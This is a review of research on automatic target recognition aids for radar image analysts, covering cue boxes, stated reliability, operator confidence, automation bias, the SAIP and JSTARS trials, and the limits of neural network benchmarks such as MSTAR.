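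Because a launcher was always present, the volunteers in Ohio never had to decide whether one was there, so the experiment also could not show whether the boxes lowered their criterion. They expected a launcher every time, whereas a person searching a province for a few launchers expects very few targets. Such expectations can strongly affect false alarms. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon, compared observers who had come to expect many targets with others who expected fewer. False alarms rose with clutter in the first group, but this relationship did not hold in the second. IDA concluded that the observers' state affected false alarms much more than clutter did, and advised against using its own model to predict false alarms until it had done more tests.

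### Did the false boxes do the harm?

The boxes might have had no overall effect because accurate ones helped and inaccurate ones hurt. See and colleagues added an unplanned analysis to test this after noticing how poorly people did when every box was on clutter. Accuracy on those images was 71%, significantly below the 79% without boxes. Correct answers also took longer, averaging 8.3 seconds overall and 14.5 seconds among the pines. The researchers concluded that an aid whose cues are all false is worse than no aid. See, Davis and Kuperman repeated the conclusion at a conference the following July in *Aided and unaided operator performance with synthetic aperture radar imagery* (1998).

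The 71% and the 79% are hard to compare because the first covers only the 60 images on which the software missed all the vehicles, while the second covers all 180. If those 60 images were harder, people would have done worse on them even without any boxes. This is plausible because a vehicle that a contrast detector misses may also be hard for a person to see.

The results on open ground suggest that the sets did differ in difficulty. Every volunteer found the launcher in every open-ground image when all four boxes were on clutter, but only 86% of answers were correct when the boxes covered all three vehicles. It's hard to see how false boxes could help more than good ones, so the simplest explanation is that the second set was harder.

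The results among the pines can be read in two ways. If the three sets of images were equally hard, people without boxes would have scored 63% on each. In that case, false boxes lowered scores by 12 percentage points, boxes on all three vehicles raised them by 19, and boxes on the launcher and the truck lowered them by 10. The last drop would be odd for an aid that had marked the target correctly. If instead the boxes had no effect, people without them would have scored 51%, 53% and 82% on the three sets. Those scores average 62%, close to the measured average of 63% without boxes, so this reading fits the published results just as well.

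Each volunteer had seen the same images without boxes, so the researchers could have settled whether false boxes did harm by comparing the scores set by set. However, See and colleagues give the scores without boxes only by site and never split them by where the boxes fell. Their data may well show that false boxes did harm, but their report doesn't establish it. Even in the results they do report, accuracy fell significantly but d' did not.

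The small number of images is a further reason for caution. The researchers started from 87 images and made mirror copies of eleven, so the 180 presentations used at most 98 different pictures. Each combination of site and box pattern had about eleven pictures on average, so a few difficult ones could have shifted its score considerably. Memory may also have made a real effect of the boxes look smaller, because someone who had found a launcher in the first half of the session could have recognised the picture in the second.

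Earlier experiments give only limited support to the claim of harm. In Jauer's simulation, three false alarms removed the benefit of cueing but did not push performance below the unaided level. In Fulkerson's experiment and the better conditions of the 1997 experiment, a correct mark accompanied the false ones. An image with only false marks is a more severe test, and is what an operator would see most of the time in a wide search.

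Boxing all three vehicles was the only condition in which d' was significantly higher than without boxes, but the sets of images may again account for some of the difference. The instructions may account for more. The volunteers knew to look for three bright echoes close together, so a cluster of three boxes would have shown them where the group was, a clue that a launcher hidden on its own would not give.

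### More confidence without more accuracy

The confidence result doesn't have this problem, because it compares the same images with and without boxes. Mean confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 6 with the boxes on, while accuracy stayed at 79%. Among the pines, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8, although accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

People could be much less accurate but only slightly less confident. Among the pines, they chose the launcher in 53% of the images with boxes on the launcher and the truck, and rated their confidence at 4.3. When the boxes covered all three vehicles, accuracy at the same site was 82%, but confidence was only 4.6. With two boxes, people may have chosen between the boxed vehicles roughly at random, which would have made them right half the time. The boxes would then have directed them to the vehicles without helping them tell a launcher from a truck. See and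 colleagues didn't report which wrong objects people chose, so this is a guess.

The volunteers' confidence depended on what the boxes marked. When every box among the pines was on clutter, confidence fell to 2.5, so the volunteers seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Confidence rose when the boxes were on things that looked like vehicles, whether or not the volunteers could then pick the right one.

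See and colleagues regarded the extra confidence as a benefit. They suggested that the software's agreement reassured people, and argued that, other things being equal, a confident operator is better than one with no faith in their own abilities. The argument has some merit when a launcher may leave within minutes, because hesitating after finding it can have the same result as missing it.

But the gain in confidence is useful only if it is larger for right answers than for wrong ones, and the researchers didn't report the two separately. Among the pines, nearly four answers in ten were wrong with or without the boxes. An operator who is more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to ask for another image before a strike. A commander who judges the evidence by the operator's confidence could then approve a strike because of the boxes, even though they hadn't made the identification more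 accurate.

The ratings cannot show whether the volunteers were overconfident. A rating of 4 on this scale doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right, so 3.1 may have been too low for people who were right 63% of the time. If the researchers had asked for percentages, they could have compared them with how often the volunteers were right. The experiment does show that a designer can't take an operator's greater confidence as evidence that an aid is working.

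### Finding launchers without cues

In the same research programme, a sharper radar image seems to have helped more than the boxes did. Davis, See, Shacklett and Kuperman (1996) showed observers uncued images from the Florida flights, at the F-15E's normal resolution and in the new mode. The detection rate for the launcher rose from 87% to 94% with the sharper images. This result is only loosely comparable with the result for the boxes, because these observers also had to decide whether a launcher was present.

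Sharper images seem to help with this task only up to a point. See and Kuperman (1995) tested simulated images at four resolutions and found that detection improved as resolution got finer, down to 3 feet (0.9 m), at which a launcher is about 15 pixels long. At 1 foot, people were quicker to reject images without a launcher but no better at finding one. When a scene had more trees, people found no fewer launchers but mistook other objects for launchers more often.

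*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, by See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998), used more experienced observers. Nine of the ten were airmen, including pilots, weapons officers and radar navigators, though only two used SAR images in their current jobs. Each judged 312 different simulated scenes five times, for a total of 1,560 images. The scenes had 15, 45 or 135 trees, a resolution of 2 or 4 feet (0.6 or 1.2 m), and up to three American M-548 cargo carriers, which observers might mistake for a launcher. About a quarter of the scenes contained no launcher, so the researchers could measure false alarms as well as hits.

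The observers found about 93% of the launchers and made false alarms at a rate of about 4%, for a d' of 3.4. They were only slightly cautious, with a criterion of 0.16. No observer reported a launcher in a scene without vehicles. Resolution had no significant effect on accuracy, although they were slower and less confident with the coarser images. Heavy clutter lowered d' only from 3.5 to 3.4.

The launcher's orientation mattered more. Sensitivity was about 3.6 when the launcher stood at an angle to the radar and 3.2 when it faced directly towards or away from it. Confidence fell much further, from about 2.6 out of 3 to about 1.8. In the 1997 experiment, boxes had raised confidence without improving accuracy, so in both experiments changes in observers' confidence were not a good guide to changes in their accuracy.

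The observers rarely mistook the M-548 cargo carrier for the launcher. When they reported a launcher in a scene that contained one, they pointed to the right object 99.3% of the time and to a cargo carrier 0.5% of the time. They took about 0.3 seconds longer when a scene contained two or more carriers. See and colleagues concluded that the M-548 was a poor test, even though developers of recognition software often used it as one. The M-548 runs on tracks, while the launcher has wheels, and at 5.9 m it is less than half the launcher's length. The researchers proposed trying the M-520, a wheeled truck 9.8 m long.

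The vehicles were computer models in simulated scenery, and the observers saw each scene five times. Their hit rate rose from 90% in the first round to 99% in the fifth. The high scores therefore don't mean that aircrew could find launchers reliably in the field. The 1997 volunteers, who were less experienced, had much more difficulty with real images of a launcher beside a truck of similar layout. The simulated result is most useful as a warning that an aid has little room to show any benefit if people already find 93% of the targets.

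### When the software suggests a name

Three American experiments around 1990 used infrared images of seven types of ship to test software that suggested names for objects. See and colleagues reported better results from this than they later got from boxes. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) found that people named more ships correctly with the software's suggestions, even when only half of the suggestions were right. They were also more confident. A suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a blind guess among seven types, which would be right about 14% of the time.

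Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the test with limits of two to eight seconds. Suggestions improved accuracy significantly when they were right 70% or 90% of the time, but not when they were right 50% of the time. Even the best software saved only about 0.3 seconds per ship. Adams (1991) found the largest benefit when the software was accurate and the image badly distorted. This agrees with the 1997 launcher experiment, where people appeared to gain most from good boxes among the pines, though the doubt about the image sets applies there too.

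Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) compared ways of presenting the software's results. Their artificial scenes showed seven to ten black silhouettes on a distorted background, and about half were targets. The software put a square around each object it classified as a target, and the participant could then ask for more information. In one version this was the closest matching target, in another the closest match with a confidence rating, and in a third the three closest matches in order. The ranked list resembled the sets of possible labels that later researchers tested.

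The software found 90% of the targets in every version, but its false-alarm rate was either 10% or 40%. People always did better with the software than without it. The ranked list gave the best results of the three when the false-alarm rate was 10% and the worst when it was 40%. The review doesn't explain the reversal. Perhaps when the software marked a harmless object, the list offered three wrong names, and people could persuade themselves that one was right.

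If so, a designer cannot choose the best display without knowing how accurate the software will be in actual use. The designer also cannot rely on users' preferences. Most participants said they would want the single match with a confidence rating when time was short, although the ranked list had produced better results when the software was accurate.

Even the inaccurate software produced a higher share of true marks than software would in a real search. With equal numbers of targets and other objects, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40% mean that about 69% of the marks are true. In the launcher experiment, only one box in six was on the launcher, and in a search of a whole country the share could be well under 1%. The finding that help from software always beats no help may not hold when so few marks are true.

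Entin and Entin (1997) ran a follow-up with the confidence-rating version. People were again more accurate with the software than without it, and they had more hits and fewer false alarms when using its more accurate form. But they took about 25% longer to decide, whether the software was accurate or not. See and colleagues thought the delay might be the time it took to call up the extra information. Displaying everything at once might avoid some of the delay, though people would still have to read the information. Analysts using the Pentagon's SAIP system had two minutes for each scene, so taking 25% longer would add 30 seconds.

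## Analysts' displays and stated reliability from 1995

Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP) was the Pentagon's attempt to build recognition software into the routine work of trained image analysts. IMINT means intelligence drawn from images. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new military technology, started the project. According to Novak and colleagues, seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed about thirty minutes during a conflict to report on the launchers, tanks and trucks in the imagery. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor were to do it in five. That would cut the labour from 240 person-minutes to 15, but the comparison leaves out the quality of the reports.

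The US Army had already set a similar goal. *Imagery Exploitation System/Balanced Technology Initiative* (Esch, 1992) describes software that looked for whole military units and marked them on the image before an analyst opened it. It was meant to process a square ten nautical miles on a side in under five minutes, with 90% of the results correct. In a blind test on 33 images, the software identified 2 regiments, 45 battalions and 36 companies of real enemy forces. Those counts don't include the units it missed or any it marked wrongly, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

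### What reached the SAIP screen

SAIP had the same three stages as the 1993 system, plus programs that checked whether the terrain suited a vehicle and whether an object had been there in earlier images. The software combined these checks with the discriminator's measurements into one score for how much each object resembled a target, discarded the low-scoring objects and ranked the rest. The classifier worked down the ranking, and if time ran out it left the remaining objects unnamed. A final program searched for groups that matched known deployment patterns, such as that of a tank battalion.

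For each object the classifier had processed, the analyst could see a suggested type, a confidence value, a sharpened image of the object and the stored pictures that matched it best. The pictures gave the analyst some way to check the suggested type, unlike the plain boxes in the 1997 launcher experiment. If no stored picture matched well enough, the label was "unknown".

The designers chose to show analysts whole scenes, with the marks as cues, rather than only the patches around the marks. Sisterson and colleagues explain that an analyst needs the surroundings to judge what an object is. The designers also required an analyst to look at all incoming imagery, at least at low resolution, to catch targets the software had missed. The low-resolution view may have been too coarse for that. The design shrank the overview by a factor of 12. If that applied in each direction, as the size of the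 image files suggests, one pixel covered 12 by 12 m, an area larger than a vehicle. An analyst could have noticed a road or a clearing in the overview, but probably not an unmarked truck. The full-resolution image arrived later, and an analyst with two minutes per scene would have had to choose where to look in it.

Every type of target and unit had a high, medium or low priority, and each scene took the priority of the most important thing marked in it. Analysts always received high-priority scenes first. One object wrongly marked as a launcher could therefore send a whole scene to the front of the queue. If the software missed a real launcher, analysts might receive that scene later, with no mark to draw their attention to the launcher.

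An analyst pressed a button to call up the next scene. The marks and the overview came first, followed by the full image, maps and any reports of intercepted signals from the area. The analyst could add, delete or relabel marks, and then wrote the report. If still unsure about an object, the analyst could ask for another radar pass at 0.3 m resolution. When the analysts fell behind, the system stored scenes until they were ready.

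The two minutes seem short given how many false marks the analyst might have to check. The radar covered 2.3 km² a second and took a minute to produce a scene, so each scene covered 138 km². At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, the rate Novak's team measured after the classifier, a scene would contain about 14 false marks. At the rate of 1 per square kilometre measured before the classifier, it would contain about 138, leaving the analyst less than a second for each. The terrain and change checks, which that test left out, should have removed some of these false marks.

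### What the SAIP tests measured

Most published tests covered the software without its users. With radar images at 1 m resolution, the classifier gave the right answer for 70% of the vehicle images. For two types of vehicle it had never been shown, the right answer was "unknown". It correctly classified 185 of 196 images of one of these, an army truck, as unknown. But it misidentified 110 of 194 images of the other, the Humvee (a light American utility vehicle), as armoured vehicles, most often as an American personnel carrier.

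An analyst was supposed to catch such errors, and requesting a higher-resolution image might have helped. At 0.3 m resolution, with the same sharpening, the classifier rejected 223 of 244 Humvee images. But the analyst would first have had to doubt the classifier's label, and these tests did not measure how often that happened.

In the spring of 1997 the contractors installed SAIP in a military van and connected it to the radar of a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft during exercises in California and New Mexico. Over seven flights, SAIP received 1,529 batches of images in just under 24 hours of collection, about one a minute. Sisterson and colleagues report that it ran reliably and well within its capacity, and that the analysts "seemed pleased with the general capabilities of this prototype system".

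The exercises therefore showed that the machinery could keep up. Sisterson's account does not give the number of vehicles the analysts found, the number they misidentified or the time they spent on each report. Testing the main claim for SAIP, that three people could do in five minutes what eight had done in thirty, requires all three figures. It also requires a comparison group, because analysts given five minutes and no marks might have found most of the same targets.

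The software did not transform analysts' work in the years that followed. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, argues that analysts' skills kept improving but that nobody made a parallel effort to build those skills into models and shared data. This is an advocate's account, but it fits the shortage of published results on analysts and software working together.

### Four operators on a radar aircraft

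Later in 1997 the US Air Force tried launcher-recognition software on JSTARS, a large aircraft whose crew watch vehicles on the ground by radar. Sandia National Laboratories had written the software, which ran on sharper images than the aircraft normally produced. *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) draws on the views of four crew members and on one human-factors engineer's observations of the crew at work on an 11-hour flight.

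The software drew a box around each suspicious object. It gave each object that passed every stage of processing one of three labels: "TEL UP" for a launcher with its missile raised to fire, "TEL DOWN" for a launcher with its missile stowed, and "TEL OFF" for a launcher without a missile. The display also gave the object's position in the image. An optional window showed the probability the software had assigned, and coloured boxes showed which stage of processing each object had reached.

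The operators rated each item from 1 to 5 for its effect on their awareness of the situation and on their workload. A 3 meant no effect, and higher numbers were better, so a workload score above 3 meant less work. All four rated awareness and three rated workload. These averages come from the individual ratings:

| | Awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 4.75 | 2.3 |
| Coordinates | 4.25 | 3.0 |
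| Box | 4.75 | 3.7 |
| Results window | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Colour coding | 4.75 | 3.3 |

The averages printed in the report differ slightly for labels and coordinates, apparently because someone pooled the two. More important, the appendix doesn't quite support Riegler and colleagues' conclusion that the software improved awareness "without increasing workload". Of the three operators who rated workload, one said that every item increased it somewhat, and another said the same of the labels and the results window.

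All four operators found the overlaid information useful, and two said the boxes helped them find possible targets quickly. Three asked for a confidence figure on the main display. One wanted something simple, "like 60, 70, 80%", to use in targeting decisions, and another suggested adding a percentage to the label. The software already showed a probability in the optional window, which had the lowest score for awareness, so the operators were mostly asking for that number to be moved to the main display.

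Four people are enough to find many faults in a display. One operator noticed that cropping an image erased its latitude and longitude. Another complained that the newest files were at the bottom of the list, and that opening the radar image hid the normal display, so he lost sight of the wider situation. A single complaint of this kind is worth acting on because anyone can check it by repeating the steps.

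Four people are too few to show how widely an opinion is shared. If only half of all operators would find the marks useful, four chosen at random would still all call them useful one time in sixteen. These four were not chosen at random, and some saw parts of the system only in a laboratory demonstration. One had no earlier experience with SAR. Another praised the sharper images but said he lacked the training and experience to identify objects in them.

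The analysts' opinions also can't show that anyone identified launchers more accurately, because the evaluation did not count hits or false alarms. In the 1997 experiment with cue boxes, people felt surer of their answers but were not right more often. The same could have happened on the aircraft, and the questionnaire results would still have looked like a success. Testing accuracy requires having the same analysts read comparable images with and without marks, as Israeli researchers did ten years later.

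### Telling analysts how many marks are right

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) studied 12 expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force for *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, which they presented at a conference in London that August. Their images came from MSTAR, the US military data set of vehicle signatures from the 1990s. The researchers placed 10 to 18 objects in each background scene, some targets and some distractors, and arranged the targets according to common combat doctrine. The analysts clicked on every object they took to be a target.

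In three blocks of twelve images each, red rectangles marked some of the objects. Before each block, the researchers told the analysts what share of the marks was correct: 80%, 50% or 33%. The researchers paired each marked block with an unmarked block that showed mirror images of the same scenes. Comparing the two should cancel out differences in difficulty between scenes, the main weakness of the earlier experiment with boxes around launchers.

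The criterion in the table is calculated here from the published rates. Take the 80% condition. Without marks the hit rate was 57.6% and the false-alarm rate 17.7%, so

c = −½ [z(0.576) + z(0.177)] = −½ (0.19 − 0.93) = 0.37

With marks, the rates were 71.0% and 27.3%, and the same formula gives 0.03.

| Share of marks correct | Hits, without → with marks | False alarms, without → with marks | Criterion, without → with marks |
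|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% | 0.12 → 0.38 |

When analysts knew that most marks were right, hits rose by 13 percentage points and false alarms by 10. When they knew that most were wrong, hits fell by 14 points and false alarms by 5. At a stated reliability of 50%, almost nothing changed. Setter and colleagues concluded that the stated reliability had changed how readily the analysts said "target", but not their ability to recognise one. They advised developers to give analysts valid estimates of a system's reliability.

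The effect on hits is statistically strong, but the effect on false alarms is borderline. Its p-value is reported as below 0.051, and the usual threshold is 0.05.

A bigger reservation is that the results without marks varied. The unaided hit rate was 58% in the block paired with 80% reliability, but 69% and 66% in the others. With no marks in these images, either the scenes or the analysts' habits differed. Part of the gain at 80% may therefore reflect an unusually cautious unaided block. A rough check is to compare all three aided blocks with the average of the unaided ones, which has a criterion of about 0.20. The aided values of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.38 still fall in the expected order, but the gain in hits at 80% shrinks from 13 points to 7, while the loss at 33% remains about 12. The shift in caution looks real, but its size at 80% is uncertain.

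### A contradiction in the sensitivity figures

The claim that recognition itself did not change rests on d', and the published figures for d' contradict one another. The paper prints values with and without marks, followed by the difference:

| Share of marks correct | d' with marks | d' without marks | Printed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.789 | 1.581 | −0.208 |
| 50% | 1.427 | 1.489 | 0.062 |
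| 33% | 1.327 | 1.076 | −0.251 |

For hits and false alarms, the paper subtracts the unaided value from the aided one. Doing the same for d' gives +0.208, −0.062 and +0.251, each with the opposite sign to the one printed. Either someone subtracted in the wrong order or the two column headings were swapped. If the subtraction was reversed, the marks helped at 80% and 33%, but if the headings were swapped, the marks did harm at both.

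The average hit and false-alarm rates imply that d' rose by 0.04 at 80%, did not change at 50% and fell by 0.19 at 33%. The average of twelve people's d' values need not equal the d' of their average rates, so some disagreement with the printed columns is normal. But at 33% the average rates suggest harm, while the printed columns show a gain.

Setter and colleagues describe all the differences as close to zero, and they found no significant effect of reliability on them. Their test compared the change in d' across the three reliability levels, so it doesn't show that each change was zero. With 12 analysts, a real change of 0.2 could easily go undetected. A drop of 0.25 from a d' near 1.3 would matter to anyone who has to tell a launcher from a truck.

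Marks with 80% accuracy didn't clearly raise d', which is also slightly puzzling. If half the objects in a scene are targets, a mark is informative, and analysts can use it by accepting marked objects more readily and unmarked ones less readily. This would raise their overall hit rate and lower their overall false alarm rate, increasing d'. Analysts who became readier to click on every object would raise both rates. The published rates combine marked and unmarked objects, so readers can't tell which of these the analysts did.

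### Over-trust, under-trust and unmarked ground

Setter and colleagues list three ways marks can mislead an analyst. An analyst who trusts the software too much accepts its false marks. One who has seen it fail may stop using it even when it could help. An analyst may also look only at the marked objects, an error psychologists call attentional tunnelling.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It takes two forms, over-trust, in which a person acts on a wrong mark, and tunnelling, in which a person fails to act because there is no mark. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on both and found that the bias affects experts as well as beginners. They also concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. An air force therefore can't assume that experienced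 analysts are immune.

The type of error software makes seems to affect which kind of trust people lose. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009) reviews work suggesting that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alert, while misses make them less willing to relax when there is none. In a radar search, analysts constantly see false marks and could learn to discount them. They seldom discover a miss, because someone usually has to find the launcher by other means. Analysts therefore have far fewer chances to learn to search unmarked ground than to learn to ignore marks.

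People's use of automation also depends on their confidence in their own skill. In an experiment by Lee and Moray that Spain describes, people ran a simulated orange-juice plant and chose between automatic and manual control of its pumps. When a pump failed, their trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault, and after a severe fault it did not recover at once. Lee and Moray later found that trust alone did not predict which control people used. The difference between their trust in the automatic control and their confidence in their own skill was a better predictor. On this view, a novice and an expert could respond quite differently to the same marks, which is a reason to test displays on the people who will use them.

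The shift in the Israeli analysts' criterion should not be taken as proof of over-trust or under-trust, because changing one's caution is the right response to reliable information about the odds. Let p be the probability that an object is a target before the analyst has looked at it. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

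For an observer with a d' of 1.15, close to the analysts' unaided level, this gives a criterion of −1.2 for an object with an 80% chance of being a target, 0 at 50% and about +0.6 at 33%. The analysts shifted their criterion in the right direction each time. Their average criterion moved much less than these figures, but that average includes the unmarked objects, so the small shift does not show that they underused the information.

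In a scene with as many distractors as targets, the 80% marks added about seven false alarms for every ten extra hits. That tradeoff may be good when each click leads to another radar pass, but terrible when it leads to a strike.

The study cannot show whether the analysts neglected the unmarked objects either. To show that, the researchers would have had to report hits on unmarked targets separately and compare them with hits on the same targets in the mirror images. Fewer hits than in the mirror images would be good evidence of tunnelling. The objects were also few and compact enough to inspect one by one. Tunnelling would probably be worse in a wide search, where an analyst has many square kilometres of unmarked ground to cover.

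The reliability figure that analysts received could encourage them to look only at the software's marks. "80% reliable" meant that 80% of the marks were on targets, but the figure did not measure how many targets were unmarked. Software that marked only one launcher in ten but made no false marks would be 100% reliable by this definition, and an analyst who looked only at its marks would miss nine launchers out of ten. Analysts need to know the share of marks that are correct to judge a mark, and the share of targets that are marked to decide how hard to search elsewhere.

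### How reliable an aid must be to help

The best-known minimum reliability for a useful aid, about 70%, comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which pooled the results of 20 studies of people using alarms and other diagnostic aids. Performance rose steadily with the aid's reliability, and below that level people did worse with the aid than without it. See and colleagues had drawn a similar figure from the earlier literature on target recognition. *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, the report on the rating experiments by Becker's team, also proposed a cut-off, but only for perceived value.

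"Reliability" has several meanings in these studies, so a single threshold is ambiguous, even though it appeals to people who write specifications. It can mean the share of all judgements that are right, the share of targets found or the share of marks that are correct. These measures may be similar when targets are as common as non-targets, but they differ enormously when targets are rare. In the example of 100 launchers in 140,000 km², the software finds 90% of the targets, but over 99% of its marks are wrong, so it meets a 70% threshold for targets found and falls far short of the same threshold for correct marks.

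The Israeli study measured reliability as the share of marks that were correct, and its results don't clearly show that marks begin to help at 70%. If a hit and a correct rejection are equally valuable, and targets and distractors are again assumed to be equal in number, the marks gave a small net gain at 80%, no gain or loss at 50% and a loss at 33%. The point at which marks begin to help could be anywhere between 33% and 80%, and it would move if false alarms were given a different weight. The analysts also knew the reliability in advance. People who have to work it out might trust bad marks for longer, or give up on good ones after an early mistake.

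The 70% figure is best treated as a warning that poor aids can do harm, not as a minimum standard for radar software, because marks can be worth having even when most are false, if they are quick to check. They would harm a search only if checking them took time analysts could have used better, or if analysts stopped looking anywhere else.

### A confidence value for each object

Setter and colleagues had given their analysts one figure for a whole block of images. They suggested that a system attaching a confidence value to each object would work better, but they did not test it. Analysts would then be lenient with the objects most likely to be targets and strict with the rest, so hits would rise without the extra false alarms. The JSTARS operators had requested something similar, for a practical rather than a statistical reason. *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter,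 Marciano and colleagues, 2008), from the Haifa group's next project, compared two kinds of magnifier and examined a reference window with optical images, radar images and sketches of the vehicles.

The reasoning behind the proposal is sound, and a worked example shows how much it might achieve. The example has 100 targets and 100 non-targets. The software gives half of these objects a score of 80% and the other half 20%. The scores are well calibrated, so the high group contains 80 targets and 20 non-targets, and the low group contains 20 targets and 80 non-targets. The analyst has a d' of 1.15 and an ordinary criterion of 0.20, and judges each image independently of the software's score.

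The table compares four ways of using the scores. "Small shift" means the analyst uses the criteria found in the Israeli study, 0.03 for the high group and 0.38 for the low one. "Full shift" means the analyst uses −1.2 and +1.2, the values from the formula above. The last two columns repeat the calculation for scores that have become worthless, with 50 targets and 50 non-targets in each group.

| How the analyst uses the scores | Hits, honest scores | False alarms, honest scores | Hits, worthless scores | False alarms, worthless scores |
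|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 65 | 22 | 65 | 22 |
| Small shift | 68 | 19 | 64 | 22 |
| Full shift | 82 | 18 | 61 | 39 |
| Accepts the high group without looking | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

If the scores are as reliable as stated, hits can go up while false alarms go down, as Setter's team says. But an analyst who adjusts only slightly in response to the score gains little and does worse than someone who accepts every high score without looking at the image. To get most of the benefit, the analyst has to let the score overrule a fairly strong visual impression, which trained analysts may be reluctant to do.

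When the confidence scores are worthless, the analyst who shifts fully in response to them makes 39 false alarms instead of 22 and finds fewer targets, while the one who barely shifts does almost no worse. A cautious response therefore limits the harm from bad scores, but gives up some accuracy when the scores are good. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the scores are to remain reliable in a new place, against vehicles new to the software. SAIP's errors on the Humvee suggest that they may not.

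The example generously assumes that the software and the analyst make independent mistakes. Both work from the same radar echoes, so a high score may make the analyst more confident without adding much evidence. Scores would be more useful if they were based on something the analyst can't easily see, such as a comparison with hundreds of stored signatures.

Two years later, Spain tested part of the idea. He asked 115 participants to find hidden targets in simulated SAR images with the help of an imperfect aid. Its advice came with a stated confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%, and he described the aid to some people as an expert and to others as a novice. Both the stated confidence and the description affected how far people trusted the aid and followed its advice, especially when the images were poor. People made more false alarms as the stated confidence rose, and also when he described the aid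 as an expert.

More false alarms at high confidence are not necessarily a mistake. In the example above, the analyst who shifts fully accepts about 15 of the 20 non-targets in the high group but still makes the fewest false alarms overall, because they accept so few in the low group. The proposal depends just as much on people becoming stricter when confidence is low, but Spain found that participants trusted the aid too much at low confidence. He inferred that they had judged its ratings by analogy instead of working out what they implied. Taken literally, a 25% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question means the opposite answer has a 75% chance of being right.

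If the two aids were equally accurate, the extra false alarms with the "expert" are harder to defend, because the description was then no evidence about the image. A supplier's reputation or a product name that suggests reliability could have the same effect on an analyst. The Israeli specialists, who were not the participants in this study, had at least moved their criterion in the right direction when told that only a third of the marks were correct. A proper test of the proposal would give analysts like them a separate value for each object, then repeat the exercise with images for which those values were no longer accurate.

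## Neural networks and the gap between test scores and field conditions

Most research on radar recognition now uses neural networks, programs that adjust their internal numbers, sometimes millions of them, until their answers match a set of labelled examples. If a system gave analysts a confidence value for each object, that value would probably come from such a network. On the field's best-known test, networks name about 99% of vehicles correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten recognition methods on a newer data set, in surroundings that the training images had not covered, and the methods scored between 13% and 34%.

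### Ten vehicles on grass

The 99% comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), the American data set from which the Israeli researchers took their vehicles. Sandia National Laboratories collected the images from the air in the 1990s, at a resolution of 30 cm. They show two types of tank, four armoured personnel carriers, an artillery vehicle, an air-defence vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image is a small square with one vehicle in the middle. The vehicles stood on flat grass. MSTAR covers three grassland sites, but most of the public images come from one of them.

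In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17° below horizontal, then identifies the vehicle types in 3,203 images taken at 15°. Six of the ten types have about 299 training images each, taken from all around the vehicle at intervals of roughly 1.2°. For almost every test image of these types, the network has therefore already trained on an image of the same individual vehicle from nearly the same direction.

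The extended tests change the conditions more. In one, researchers train on images taken at 17° and test on images taken at 30° and 45°, usually with only three of the ten types. In another, they train on one BMP-2 personnel carrier and one T-72 tank, then test on other vehicles of the same models. They also test on vehicles in a different configuration, for instance with a turned turret or added equipment.

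In some of the extended tests, researchers alter the standard images on a computer by adding noise, blanking out 10% to 50% of the target or blurring the resolution from 0.3 to 0.7 m. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones, so 99% scores on MSTAR in two papers may come from different tests.

### Why 99% says little about the field

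Convolutional networks are usually used for these images. They pass small filters over the image, each responding to a local pattern such as a bright corner, and later layers combine the responses into a score for each class. Training adjusts the filters to reduce errors on the examples. The network can use any pattern that separates the classes, and the standard test contains many such patterns because the angle, the position and the vehicle itself hardly change.

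The network doesn't need to be designed for radar. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues adapted a network originally trained on photographs, and it scored 98.2% on the standard test.

Every MSTAR test image contains one of the ten vehicles, so the network is never tested on a parked car, a shed or an unfamiliar type of tank. SAIP's older classifier could answer "unknown", but it still gave most Humvees the wrong name. A network that must choose one of ten names will give a military name to everything the detector passes on, and in a wide search nearly all of those detections are false alarms, as the Gulf War arithmetic showed.

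Someone has also already found each vehicle and cropped the image around it, so the 99% does not account for targets that a detector or discriminator would have missed.

A third problem is that the test images and their answers have been public for more than 25 years, which makes independent evaluation difficult. A research group can try many designs and publish the one that happens to do best on those images, which is why Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf call the evaluation unrealistic. Ross and Mossing (1999), who worked on the MSTAR programme's evaluations, had already listed independence among the things people in the programme had come to understand better.

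### How much the grass gives away

In MSTAR, the ground around a vehicle greatly helps recognition methods identify it, although it should not. Researchers have known this since 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and his co-workers showed that several methods scored well by exploiting background clutter that the training and test images shared. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, reviews this work and repeats the test with a modern network.

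Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A new network trained on these frames and tested on others identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same design scored 99.1% on whole images and 98.5% on only the central 64 by 64 pixels.

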